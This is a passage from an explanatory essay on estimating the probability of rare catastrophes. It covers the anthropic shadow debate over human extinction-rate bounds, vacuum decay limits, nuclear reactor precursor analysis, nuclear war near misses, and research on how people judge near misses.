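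A worldwide count can also hide patterns between particular countries. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, examined 2,369 gaps between successive conflicts involving the same two states, including threats and shows of force. The gaps followed a power law from about 250 days to 55 years, with far more short and very long gaps than a Poisson process would produce. One conflict may make another more likely, or some pairs of states may be more hostile than others, since mixing pairs with different constant rates can produce a similar pattern. Either way, a forecaster concerned with two particular countries should give those countries' own history more weight than the world average.

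People can invent a cause for almost any pattern once they have seen it, as the companion star shows. A proposed cause deserves more weight if it also predicts something else that researchers can check. If large earthquakes had triggered others far away, they should also have triggered many smaller ones, but they did not. Clauset, Walter and colleagues found in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* that the largest conflicts between 1946 and 2008 became so deadly mainly because the fighting intensified after they had begun. If very large wars have become less likely, fewer conflicts should now escalate in this way. Researchers can check this in small and medium-sized wars as well, without waiting a century for enough large ones.

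## Does our own survival make past dangers look rarer than they were?

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to put an upper limit on the chance of extinction from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones. But if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to study the record. Some researchers think this makes our survival a poor guide to past dangers, while others think it makes no difference.

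### What 200,000 years of survival can rule out

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant extinction rate r, so the chance of surviving t years is exp(−rt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, a species has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000 the chance is about one in ten, and at 1 in 100 million survival is almost certain. They conclude that the natural extinction rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Those limits correspond to extinction risks of about 0.7% and 0.1% per century.

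These are likelihoods, so what someone should believe also depends on their prior. Someone who began with odds of nine to one in favour of a rate of 1 in 87,000 over 1 in 100 million would end up close to even odds. The 1 in 14,000 limit is much firmer because few people have a prior strong enough to outweigh a factor of a million.

A longer record gives lower limits. Some fossils from Morocco that may belong to our species are about 315,000 years old. If they do, the two limits fall to 1 in 23,000 and 1 in 137,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, gives 1 in 140,000 and 1 in 870,000. But several species of *Homo* died out in that time, so these last two limits apply to the extinction rate of the genus, not of any one species in it.

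Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their limits against other evidence. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once in 6 million years, and the fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. All of these figures imply rates well below 1 in 87,000 a year.

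Super-eruptions are more frequent (Rougier and colleagues estimate about one every 17,000 years), but few are likely to threaten the whole species. The largest eruption of the last 2 million years happened at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

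The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Our ancestors did not face nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI, so we can't use their survival to estimate how likely these are to kill everyone. We can still use it to check estimates for a natural danger that modern life has made worse. For example, someone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also think that air travel and other modern conditions have multiplied the old risk at least 14 times.

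### Why survivors might underestimate a danger

Any species that has evolved the ability to date its own fossils has a long history without extinction behind it, however dangerous that history was. Ćirković (2007) expressed this problem as a formula in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied the formula to a range of natural hazards in *Anthropic Shadow*.

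In Ćirković's example, an eruption like Toba has a 0.5 chance of happening in each million years, and humanity has a 0.1 chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have no eruption in that time, and all of them would still have people. The other 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of them. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still had people, or one in eleven, would have had an eruption. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

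The same reasoning works for any P and Q. The chance of an eruption that humanity survives is PQ, and the chance of no eruption is 1 − P. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that survivors have an eruption in their past is

PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

Dividing P by this gives (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter. For very rare eruptions it is close to 1/Q, so it would be about 10 if humanity had a one-in-ten chance of surviving one. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that for events certain to wipe out humanity, we should have no confidence in any probability based on the historical record.

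An *observation selection effect* is a link between what happened and whether anyone is there to observe it. Ćirković and colleagues coined the term *anthropic shadow* for catastrophes that we could not find in our history because they would have prevented our existence. The shadow covers more of the recent past than of the distant past, because intelligent life might still have had time to evolve after a devastating impact a billion years ago, but not after one last week.

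Ćirković and colleagues saw a possible sign of the shadow in a graph of the Earth's impact craters by age and size, which shows few large recent craters. The clearest exception is Chicxulub in Mexico, about 65 million years old. But there are simpler explanations. In an online discussion of the graph, *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, one commenter suggested that the danger from planet-killing impacts has probably fallen over time. Giant impacts are also so rare that we wouldn't expect a recent one. If they happen every 100 million years on average, there is a 99% chance that the last million years had none.

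If the bias is real, it matters most for hazards that scientists know mainly from the Earth's own past. Astronomers can search for asteroids directly and watch stars explode in other galaxies, but estimates for super-eruptions depend much more on the Earth's rocks. Ćirković and colleagues therefore consider super-eruptions perhaps the best example of such a hazard.

### A limit from the Earth's late formation

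Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that wouldn't depend on the Earth having been lucky. They considered natural events that would permanently sterilise a planet, including those that people feared a particle collider might set off. For some of these events, other planets provide such evidence. If Mars or Neptune had collapsed into a black hole, for instance, people on Earth might well have survived and could still detect its gravity, though they could no longer see it.

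That method fails for *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or find traces of it afterwards. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, most civilisations would be on planets that formed early, because few regions of space would last long enough to produce late ones.

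Suppose equal numbers of habitable planets formed 5 billion and 9 billion years after the Big Bang, and that intelligent life takes equally long to evolve on both kinds. If decay strikes each region once every billion years on average, the chance of surviving the extra 4 billion years is exp(−4), or about 2%, so only about 2% of all observers would live on late planets. If decay strikes once every 10 billion years, about 40% would. Finding ourselves on a late planet is therefore evidence against the higher rate.

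Tegmark and Bostrom did this calculation with a model of when habitable planets formed. They found with 95% confidence that sterilising events occur less than once every 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence less than about once every billion years. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because in their model that wait reduces the number of surviving early and late planets by the same factor.

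Their result also puts an upper limit on the risk from colliders. Nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, according to the safety report on the RHIC collider. If natural collisions caused one catastrophe per billion years, the chance of colliders causing one would therefore be at most one in a trillion per year. The result doesn't apply to nuclear war or other disasters that only technology makes possible, or to a natural disaster that kills every human but leaves the planet habitable.

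### How long does it take to become an observer?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the same selection effect could bias their limit on the human extinction rate. They supposed that early humans had to reach a further step, which they called *observerhood*, before they could study their own history. This step might be developing language, writing or science. For each extinction rate, they calculated the probability of a 200,000-year survival record, given that humanity lasted long enough to reach observerhood.

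They tried four models of how the step happens. In the simplest, observers arise by chance in a single step, with the same probability every year. This model weakens the limits only slightly, even if the step would normally take billions of years. The 1 in 14,000 limit becomes about 1 in 12,000, and the 1 in 87,000 limit becomes about 1 in 51,000.

The effect is small because a high extinction rate would leave only observers who had evolved quickly. Suppose a species takes a million years on average to become observers, but only 1,000 years on average to go extinct. Hardly any species would become observers, and those that did would take only about 1,000 years on average. The history they looked back on would be far shorter than 200,000 years.

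In another model, the yearly chance of observerhood rises over time, perhaps because the population grows. In a third, observerhood requires several steps in order. Both models produce a large bias only if early observerhood is almost impossible. For a species with a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 to have a typical survival record of about 200,000 years, the third model needs 16 steps. The chance of observerhood within 100,000 years is then less than 0.02%.

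In the fourth model, observerhood takes a fixed time to develop, so no species can reach it early. If that time is 200,000 years, every species that has just reached observerhood has a 200,000-year record, whether the danger was high or low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that the record would then be uninformative, but they find the model implausible. One sign that the timing wasn't fixed is that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

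They also considered how much luck the fixed-time model would require. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is exp(−20), or about 1 in 485 million, though they give it as 1 in 200 million. They argue that anyone who accepts that humanity may have been that lucky should also accept at least a tiny chance that science could have developed much sooner.

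### Survival is also evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argued that no correction was needed. If a danger is high, survivors will tend to see fewer past disasters than the true rate would suggest, but there is also much less chance that anyone will survive. Thomas showed that these two effects cancel out.

Suppose people have survived 22 periods, two of which had an eruption. As before, they had only a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption. The observed frequency is 2/22, or 1/11. According to the shadow argument, the true chance per period could easily be 1/2, because survivors would then see an eruption in about one period in eleven.

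The chance of surviving each period is 1 − P + PQ, which is 0.55 if P is 1/2 and about 0.918 if P is 1/11. The chance of surviving all 22 periods is therefore about 1 in 515,000 if P is 1/2 and about 15% if P is 1/11. Among the survivors, the number of eruptions follows a binomial distribution. Ćirković's formula gives the chance of an eruption per period in that distribution, which is 1/11 if P is 1/2 and 1/101 if P is 1/11.

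| Evidence | Chance if P = 1/2 | Chance if P = 1/11 | Which P it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving 22 periods | 1 in 515,000 | 15% | 1/11, by about 79,000 to 1 |
| Two eruptions, given survival | 28% | 1.9% | 1/2, by about 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.28% | 1/11, by about 5,150 to 1 |

The shadow argument uses only the second row. Once people know they have survived, finding two eruptions favours the higher rate by about 15 to 1. But their survival itself favours the lower rate by about 79,000 to 1, so the combined evidence favours the lower rate by about 5,150 to 1 (calculated from unrounded ratios). Even someone who began by thinking that 1/2 was 100 times as likely as 1/11 should now think 1/11 is about 50 times as likely as 1/2.

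The answer of 5,150 to 1 doesn't depend on how deadly the eruptions are. The chance that two eruptions are both survivable is Q² whether P is 1/2 or 1/11, so it cancels when we divide one likelihood by the other. That leaves the chance of two eruptions in 22 periods, which we would calculate the same way for a harmless event. Thomas compares this to tossing a coin near a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. If we know the coin came up heads twice in 22 tosses, the dog's silence is no further evidence about whether the coin is biased.

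Ćirković's factor of 5.5 is therefore correct if P is already known. People who knew that P was 1/2 should expect to find eruptions in only about one period in eleven. It doesn't follow that people who find eruptions at that rate should think P is 1/2. Thomas calls that inference a form of base-rate neglect, like judging a patient by a test result while ignoring how common the disease is.

For eruptions that always kill everyone, Q is zero and survivors can only find a count of zero. An estimated chance of zero is therefore too low, unless such eruptions are impossible. Similarly, if a coin has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, the true chance of heads is probably higher than the observed frequency of zero, but the tosses are still strong evidence that heads is unlikely.

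Thomas makes the same objection to the tests by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They took it as given that humanity had reached observerhood and considered only what the length of the record added. But reaching observerhood required surviving, which is less likely at a high extinction rate. When Thomas counts that survival as evidence, the result is the original limits under all four models. Even if observerhood always takes exactly 200,000 years, a species facing an annual extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving long enough to reach it.

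The objection also applies to Tegmark and Bostrom, who took the existence of observers as given and used only the date of the Earth's formation. Thomas would count all 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang as time without vacuum decay. At 95% confidence, that gives a limit of one event per 4.5 billion years, which is stricter than Tegmark and Bostrom's limit of one per 2.5 billion.

### When selection does mislead

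In other cases, selection can make evidence uninformative. Suppose Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She has learned almost nothing about how many small fish the pond contains. Similarly, if David interviews ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, none of them will have died of a heart attack, but this isn't evidence that the diet is good for the heart.

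Thomas changes one detail in each story. Suppose someone who knew the pond had designed the net to catch every fish in it. The size of the holes is then evidence that there are no small fish, even though Sarah still couldn't have caught one. Now suppose David had chosen his ten people at random when they were young, and all of them reached 100. If one person in 50 normally lives that long, the chance of all ten doing so would be about 1 in 10¹⁷. Their survival would therefore be very strong evidence that something was keeping them alive.

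In both versions of each story, the sample contains only large fish or only survivors. The versions differ in whether the number of small fish, or the danger, affected the chance of getting such a sample. David was going to find ten 100-year-olds whether or not their diet was healthy. But a higher rate of fatal eruptions on Earth would have made it less likely that anyone was here, so Thomas thinks we are more like the people David chose when they were young.

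Selection also misleads someone who uses the Earth's history to judge other planets. Suppose half of all planets have an eruption chance of 1/2 per period and the other half 1/11. The average is about 30%, but after 22 periods nearly all the survivors live on the safer planets and see eruptions much less often than that. Their record is a good guide to the risk on their own planet but understates the average risk across planets. This is a problem for Ćirković's original question of whether the Earth's history of catastrophes is typical of habitable planets.

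### Can anyone learn from not having died?

In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) had already made much the same case as Thomas. Crisford imagined a planet where a catastrophe never kills anyone but sometimes turns the sky permanently green. People who still see a blue sky have probably had fewer catastrophes than average. But a blue sky is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel, so people who have counted their past catastrophes can ignore the colour of the sky when estimating how common catastrophes are.

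Defenders of the shadow can reply that someone could have seen a green sky, whereas nobody can observe their own extinction. Crisford tested this reply with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, then pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is uninformative because the player couldn't have observed anything else, the player should have no preference between keeping the same gun for a second round and switching.

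A player who always keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, since the only real danger is picking the bad gun at the start. A player who always switches has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they have to fire the bad gun once.

Jonas Moss at first defended ignoring survival, because the living can only observe worlds in which they are alive. Moss conceded after considering the second round, because someone who treats survival as guaranteed when learning about the guns, but as uncertain when choosing between them, is inconsistent. Moss still felt "uncomfortable pretending we could have observed non-existence".

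A similar exchange followed when Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper on an online forum. Will Howard described a game in which a player draws balls from a jar and loses on the first red one. After many safe draws, the player must choose between drawing once more and accepting a fixed 10% chance of losing. Howard argued that everyone who reaches this choice has seen only safe draws and will conclude that the jar is safe, even if it isn't. After simulating the game, Howard withdrew the objection.

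Suppose 1,000 people play, half with safe jars (1% red balls) and half with dangerous jars (20% red balls). After 20 draws, about 409 players with safe jars and 6 with dangerous jars are still in the game. If they all draw again, about five will lose. If they all take the fixed 10% chance instead, about 41 will. The six players with dangerous jars are wrong to feel safe, but many more players would lose overall if everyone ignored their own survival as evidence.

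This depends on the prior giving some probability to safe jars. Howard pointed out that it is hard to make a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, so even after 30 heads in a row it could be foolish to stake one's life on another. Similarly, if geologists had strong physical reasons to expect frequent fatal eruptions, a long record without one might mean only that the Earth had been lucky. A Martian studying the Earth from a safe distance would reach the same conclusion, because it comes from the strong prior rather than from the observer's own survival.

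Thomas makes the central argument by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions. Jill would exist whether or not the Earth had been destroyed, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same history, and both of them know that Jack and Jill exist. The only difference is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's estimate of the eruption rate.

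### Reasoning about which observer one is

Some philosophers think that facts like "I am Jacob" can be evidence about the world. Suppose one theory says the world contains 10 people and another says 100, and Jacob considers them equally likely before he knows which person he is. If he treats himself as a random member of whichever population exists, his chance of being Jacob is 1 in 10 under the first theory and 1 in 100 under the second. Learning that he is Jacob then favours the first theory by ten to one.

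This follows from the *self-sampling assumption*, which is that people should reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers in some reference class. The assumption leads to the *doomsday argument*. If humanity will have a very long future, people alive now are among the first humans ever to live, which would be surprising if they were chosen at random, so the argument favours an early end to humanity.

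Under the *self-indication assumption*, a person's existence is also evidence for theories with more observers. In Jacob's case, the larger world starts with a ten-to-one advantage, which cancels the later shift towards the smaller one. This blocks the doomsday argument, but someone who accepts the assumption should strongly prefer any theory on which the universe has vastly more people, almost regardless of what astronomers find. Critics call this the presumptuous philosopher problem.

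If the Earth is the only inhabited planet, neither assumption produces an anthropic shadow. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Trammell worked through a world that lasts at most two periods, in which the chance of extinction after the first period is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. For someone living in the second period, both assumptions lower the probability that the chance was 1/2 from 50% to 36%. This is the same update that ordinary Bayesian reasoning gives when any event with those chances doesn't happen.

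The assumptions can give different answers if there are many inhabited planets. Suppose there are so many that some will have survivors after 22 periods whatever the eruption rate, and that P is the same on all of them, either 1/2 or 1/11. Then the fact that someone somewhere survived is no evidence about P, much as David was always going to find his 100-year-olds. If people have survived 22 periods with two eruptions, their estimate of P depends on how they think about their own place among all the observers. The table assumes that every inhabited planet has the same population in every period until a fatal eruption.

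| Rule | Odds between the two rates |
|---|---|
| Self-sampling among observers living in period 22 | 15 to 1 in favour of P = 1/2 |
| Self-sampling among observers living in any period | 560 to 1 in favour of P = 1/11 |
| Self-indication | 5,150 to 1 in favour of P = 1/11 |

Only the rule in the first row brings back the full shadow. It compares survivors with other survivors of the same age, so it ignores how few planets lasted that long. Under the second rule, the odds are lower than 5,150 to 1 because planets with fewer eruptions have more inhabitants over their whole history, which makes them less likely under the doomsday argument. Crisford sees the result as the ordinary estimate combined with the doomsday argument, not as a separate effect of missing catastrophes.

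Crisford also objects that the first rule is arbitrary. Life might develop at a different speed on other planets, so it isn't clear which observers live at "the same" point in history as we do. In the forum discussion, Lukas Finnveden and Trammell agreed that such a reference class could produce a shadow. But they didn't find an argument for using one in the 2010 paper, and Trammell knew of nobody who had made that argument. The blogger Scott Alexander was more sympathetic. He concluded that the shadow might be real if we accept assumptions about as strange as those behind other puzzles of this type.

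Thomas instead rejects the starting point of the doomsday argument. If Jacob gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads before he knows who he is, learning who he is can change that figure when the result affects how many people will exist. Ordinary beliefs about coins would then depend on the toss's distant effects on population. Thomas thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances when they know who they are, as they do in normal life, and shouldn't worry about what they would believe if they had forgotten.

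Philosophers and statisticians haven't settled on one rule. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose combining two terms: the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists, and the chance of picking that person at random from everyone in the reference class. They give the example of Alice, who was born in Wales but knows nothing about the size of any country. If she starts with a probability of 1/2 that Wales has more people than the United States, her birthplace should raise it to 3/4.

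In the 22-period example with many planets, their rule gives the 560 to 1 in the second row when the reference class includes observers from every period. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question, but leave the formal theory to later work. A class limited to period 22 seems too small for a question about survival, because it leaves out everyone whose planet didn't last that long.

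In April 2026, *anthropic shadow*, a topic page on an effective altruism forum, still presented the older view that the effect causes people to underestimate extinction risk. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) applied the idea to world politics, and a commenter compared it to believing in magic under a new name.

For many natural hazards, people can avoid choosing between these rules. The examples in the table assume that every planet has the same unknown eruption rate, but eruption rates depend on a planet's geology, so they probably vary. If half the planets had a rate of 1/2 and half had 1/11, all three rules would give odds of 5,150 to 1 in favour of 1/11, because each would compare survivors on the two kinds of planet. Finnveden made this point about a simpler case.

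Vacuum decay is harder, because its rate would presumably depend on laws of physics that are the same everywhere. The choice of rule could in principle matter a great deal here. But Tegmark and Bostrom's limit and Thomas's differ by less than a factor of two at 95% confidence, even though only Thomas's treats the Earth's survival as evidence.

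## What can near misses add to the record?

A *near miss* is an event that could have become a disaster but did not, such as a false alarm of a missile attack or two airliners passing a few metres apart. Near misses usually outnumber disasters, so they offer a larger sample. For example, Haunschild and Sullivan report in *Learning from Complexity* (2002) that the nine largest US airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year from 1986 to 1996. But analysts who use near misses also have to judge what might have happened.

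### Learning from less than one event

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, examined how organisations learn when they have very little history to learn from. One way is to learn more from each event. A plane crash adds only one event to the count, but investigators can find out what the pilots, mechanics and controllers each did, and compare several explanations of the same facts.

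Another way is to simulate histories that did not happen. This treats the actual outcome as one draw from all those the same circumstances could have produced. Suppose a hurricane turns away from a city at the last moment. Forecasters rerun their model 1,000 times with slightly different winds, and the storm hits the city in 150 runs. They can count the storm as 0.15 of a disaster instead of zero. Ten such storms would add up to 1.5 expected disasters, although there is a 20% chance that none would hit. The simulations remove the luck of the last few hours from the estimate, provided the model is right.

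Near misses are the easiest past events to simulate as disasters, because little has to change. It is much harder to say how the Cuban missile crisis would have gone under a different US president, because that would have changed hundreds of later decisions.

March and colleagues had doubts about both methods. They judged learning by its reliability, meaning whether people come to share a stable interpretation of events, and its validity, meaning whether that interpretation helps them understand and predict what happens. The two can conflict. An organisation can agree on a false story, and someone who keeps questioning it may get closer to the truth but make agreement harder. March and colleagues concluded that the methods guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge, and might not even help an organisation survive. Forecasters also can't test an imagined nuclear crisis against later events,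 as they can test a hurricane model on later storms.

### Precursor analysis

Engineers turn near misses into a rate with a simple formula:

catastrophe rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe.

If a plant has a near miss every two years and one in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe, the rate is one catastrophe in 2,000 years. The frequency of near misses and the chance that one escalates must be based on the same definition of a near miss. A looser definition raises the frequency and lowers the chance of escalation, so an analyst who counts every minor alarm but uses the escalation chance of a serious one will get far too high a rate. The calculation also covers only catastrophes that begin with the kind of near miss counted. A surprise attack with no false alarm beforehand, for example, would need a separate estimate.

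The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme since 1979 to find precursors, which are events that brought a reactor closer to core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* uses two measures. When a plant has to respond to an event, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the chance that the event would lead to core damage, given the state of the equipment at the time. When equipment is broken but isn't needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. A fault counts as a precursor if it raised that chance by at least one in a million. The NRC's list for 2024 includes an oil leak from a backup diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant, caused by a failed gasket.

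To see how the second measure works, suppose a plant has two backup generators and one is broken for three months. The plant loses outside power once in 50 years on average, and the other generator fails 2% of the time when needed. If both generators are out, there is a 10% chance that engineers can't restore power in time to save the core. With one generator broken, the rate of core damage by this route is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 4 in 100,000 a year. If neither were broken, the rate would be 50 times lower. Over three months, the fault therefore adds about 1 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage, which is ten times the threshold.

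The analysts treat equipment that failed as failed, but they give equipment that worked its usual chance of failing. Otherwise a lucky escape would lower the estimate. They must also check whether one cause could disable both generators. If the second generator has the same faulty gasket and its chance of failing is really 20%, the fault adds 1 in 10,000 to the estimate.

Some precursors have been much more serious. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about 15 centimetres deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC estimated that this had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage.

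The NRC can make such estimates because it knows how often pumps, valves and generators fail. As with the dam and its spillway gates, it estimates the chance of a rare accident from the larger records of how individual parts perform.

### Ten nuclear close calls

Nobody has similar records for the steps between a false alarm and a nuclear war. Suppose there were ten close calls in the last 80 years, or 0.125 a year. The chance of nuclear war would be about 0.13% a year if each close call had a 1% chance of escalating to one, and 1.25% a year if each had a 10% chance.

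All ten ended safely, which is some evidence about the chance of escalation. The rule of succession puts that chance at 1/12, or about 8%, and the Jeffreys estimate is 0.5/11, or about 5%. The table shows what these and other values would imply.

| Chance that a close call escalates | Rate of nuclear war | Chance that all ten end safely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13% a year | 90% |
| 5% (Jeffreys) | 0.6% a year | 63% |
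| 8% (Laplace) | 1.0% a year | 42% |
| 10% | 1.25% a year | 35% |
| 26% (95% upper limit) | 3.2% a year | 5% |

Ten near misses that all end safely are only about 2.6 times as likely if each has a 1% chance of escalating as if each has a 10% chance, so they do little to narrow the range of plausible escalation rates.

The yearly rates from the two priors are also close to the 1.2% and 0.6% for any 80 years without an event. Similarly, counting crises instead of years barely changed the forecast for an average year. With n close calls in 80 years, the first factor is n/80 and Laplace's estimate of the second is 1/(n + 2), so n almost cancels. Sixty close calls, for example, would give 1.2% a year. Knowing only that the close calls ended safely therefore adds almost nothing to knowing that those years passed without a war. Near misses improve the estimate of the average rate only with separate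 evidence of how close each one came.

Published estimates rely mainly on judgment for that evidence. *Less Hollywood, more car crash*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, compares four attempts. In one, from 2008, the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman put the risk of nuclear war from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at 0.02% to 0.5% a year. He assumed one such crisis every 50 years, a 10% to 50% chance that it leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10% to 50% chance that this use leads to full-scale war. The upper estimate is 25 times the lower one entirely because of the ranges in those last two judgments. In a later chapter, Hellman treats the yearly risk as constant for simplicity, but notes that it has varied greatly.

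Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, considered three routes to nuclear war: an international crisis, a false alarm or other accident, and a conventional war that escalates. Lundgren estimated their combined chance over 66 years at above 50%, equivalent to a constant rate of slightly over 1% a year. The absence of a nuclear war doesn't refute this estimate, since at even odds war would be avoided half the time.

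Some estimates based on near misses are so high that the absence of a nuclear war is evidence against them. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a US or Russian attack launched in response to a false alarm. It treats alarms as a Poisson process and uses a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that would have to combine for an alarm to end in a launch. Its estimates range up to 7% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such war in the last 80 years would have been about 0.3%.

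### Why historians disagree about how close they came

A 2014 Chatham House report, *Too Close for Comfort*, reviewed 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. It concluded that individual judgment, often against orders or protocol, had prevented disaster several times. Baum and colleagues compiled a longer list of 60 incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, as a first step towards estimating its probability. The lists differ in length partly because no natural line separates a near miss from a minor fault. The events also aren't independent, since several of the Chatham House cases come from the Cuban missile crisis, when leaders on both sides were already tense.

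Much of the evidence about near misses is secret or comes from memories recorded decades later. In November 1983, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. A US intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the Soviet Union may have feared a real attack and that the United States might have made relations so unstable that a small incident could have led to conflict. In 2020 the historian Simon Miles argued from Soviet-bloc sources that Moscow had not seriously expected an attack. If Miles is right, the exercise hardly counts as a near miss.

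Even when historians agree about the facts, they can disagree about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely signaled five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. Some people credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Others point out that he could not have launched anything, and that ground radar would soon have shown no missiles.

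Suppose half of all officers in Petrov's position would have reported a real attack, and senior commanders would then have had a 10% chance of believing the report and a 20% chance of launching if they did. The chance of war would have been 1%. If tension had raised the commanders' chances to 50% and 40%, the chance of war would have been 10%. Archives are unlikely to show which estimate is closer to the truth, because the commanders never had to make those decisions.

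### Did the defences work, or was it luck?

March and colleagues observed that when two planes nearly collide, people can conclude either that collisions are a real danger or that pilots are good at avoiding them, and both conclusions may be partly right. Nuclear near misses are ambiguous in the same way. In January 1961, a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* quotes a declassified report that said one simple low-voltage switch prevented a major catastrophe. Someone could reply that the switch was there to prevent an explosion and that it worked.

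What a near miss adds to the record depends on what it shows about the other defences. Suppose a bomb has three safety devices, each of which should fail in only 1% of crashes. If they fail independently, all three will fail in one crash in a million. An engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the devices share a design flaw that would make each of them fail in half of crashes. Then a plane carrying the bomb crashes, and two devices fail but the third holds.

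The chance of exactly two devices failing is about 0.03% if the devices are sound and 37.5% if they share the flaw. By Bayes' theorem, seeing two fail raises the probability of the flaw from 1% to about 93%, and the estimated chance that all three will fail in the next crash from 0.13% to about 12%. If all three had held instead, the probability of the flaw would have fallen to 0.13%, and the chance of all three failing next time to about 0.016%. The engineer should therefore be alarmed by the first result and reassured by the second, even though neither crash causes an explosion.

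In 1960, US early-warning equipment detected the rising Moon and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. Officers recognised the mistake when other sensors showed nothing. The false alarm showed that an independent check had worked, but also that the 99.9% figure was worthless, so any decision that relied on the equipment alone was riskier than it had seemed.

### People often take a near miss as a success

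Dillon and Tinsley tested how people respond to this ambiguity in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008). They asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission ended in one of three ways: success, failure, or a near miss in which a problem arose and only luck saved the spacecraft. If people were judging only the decisions, all three managers should have received similar ratings. Instead, the manager with the near miss scored about as well as the successful one, and both scored significantly better than the one whose mission failed.

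Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover when a storm might damage its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on how often wheels failed, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

Some increase in confidence would be reasonable. If wheels had failed in five of 50 storms, three more storms without damage would lower the observed frequency from 10% to 9.4%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their results suggested that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

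How people learn about a near miss also affects how they prepare. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley asked people what they would do before a hurricane. Those who read about an earlier storm that had done no harm were less likely to protect themselves than those who read nothing about earlier storms or those who read about a near miss with some obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss seemed to make people more optimistic in general, although it didn't change their appetite for risk.

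Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found the same pattern for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and fewer if they saw it as one that almost did. These experiments mostly involve hypothetical decisions, but Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data from the 1970s suggesting that people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more likely to let their flood insurance lapse.

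### Do organisations learn from incidents?

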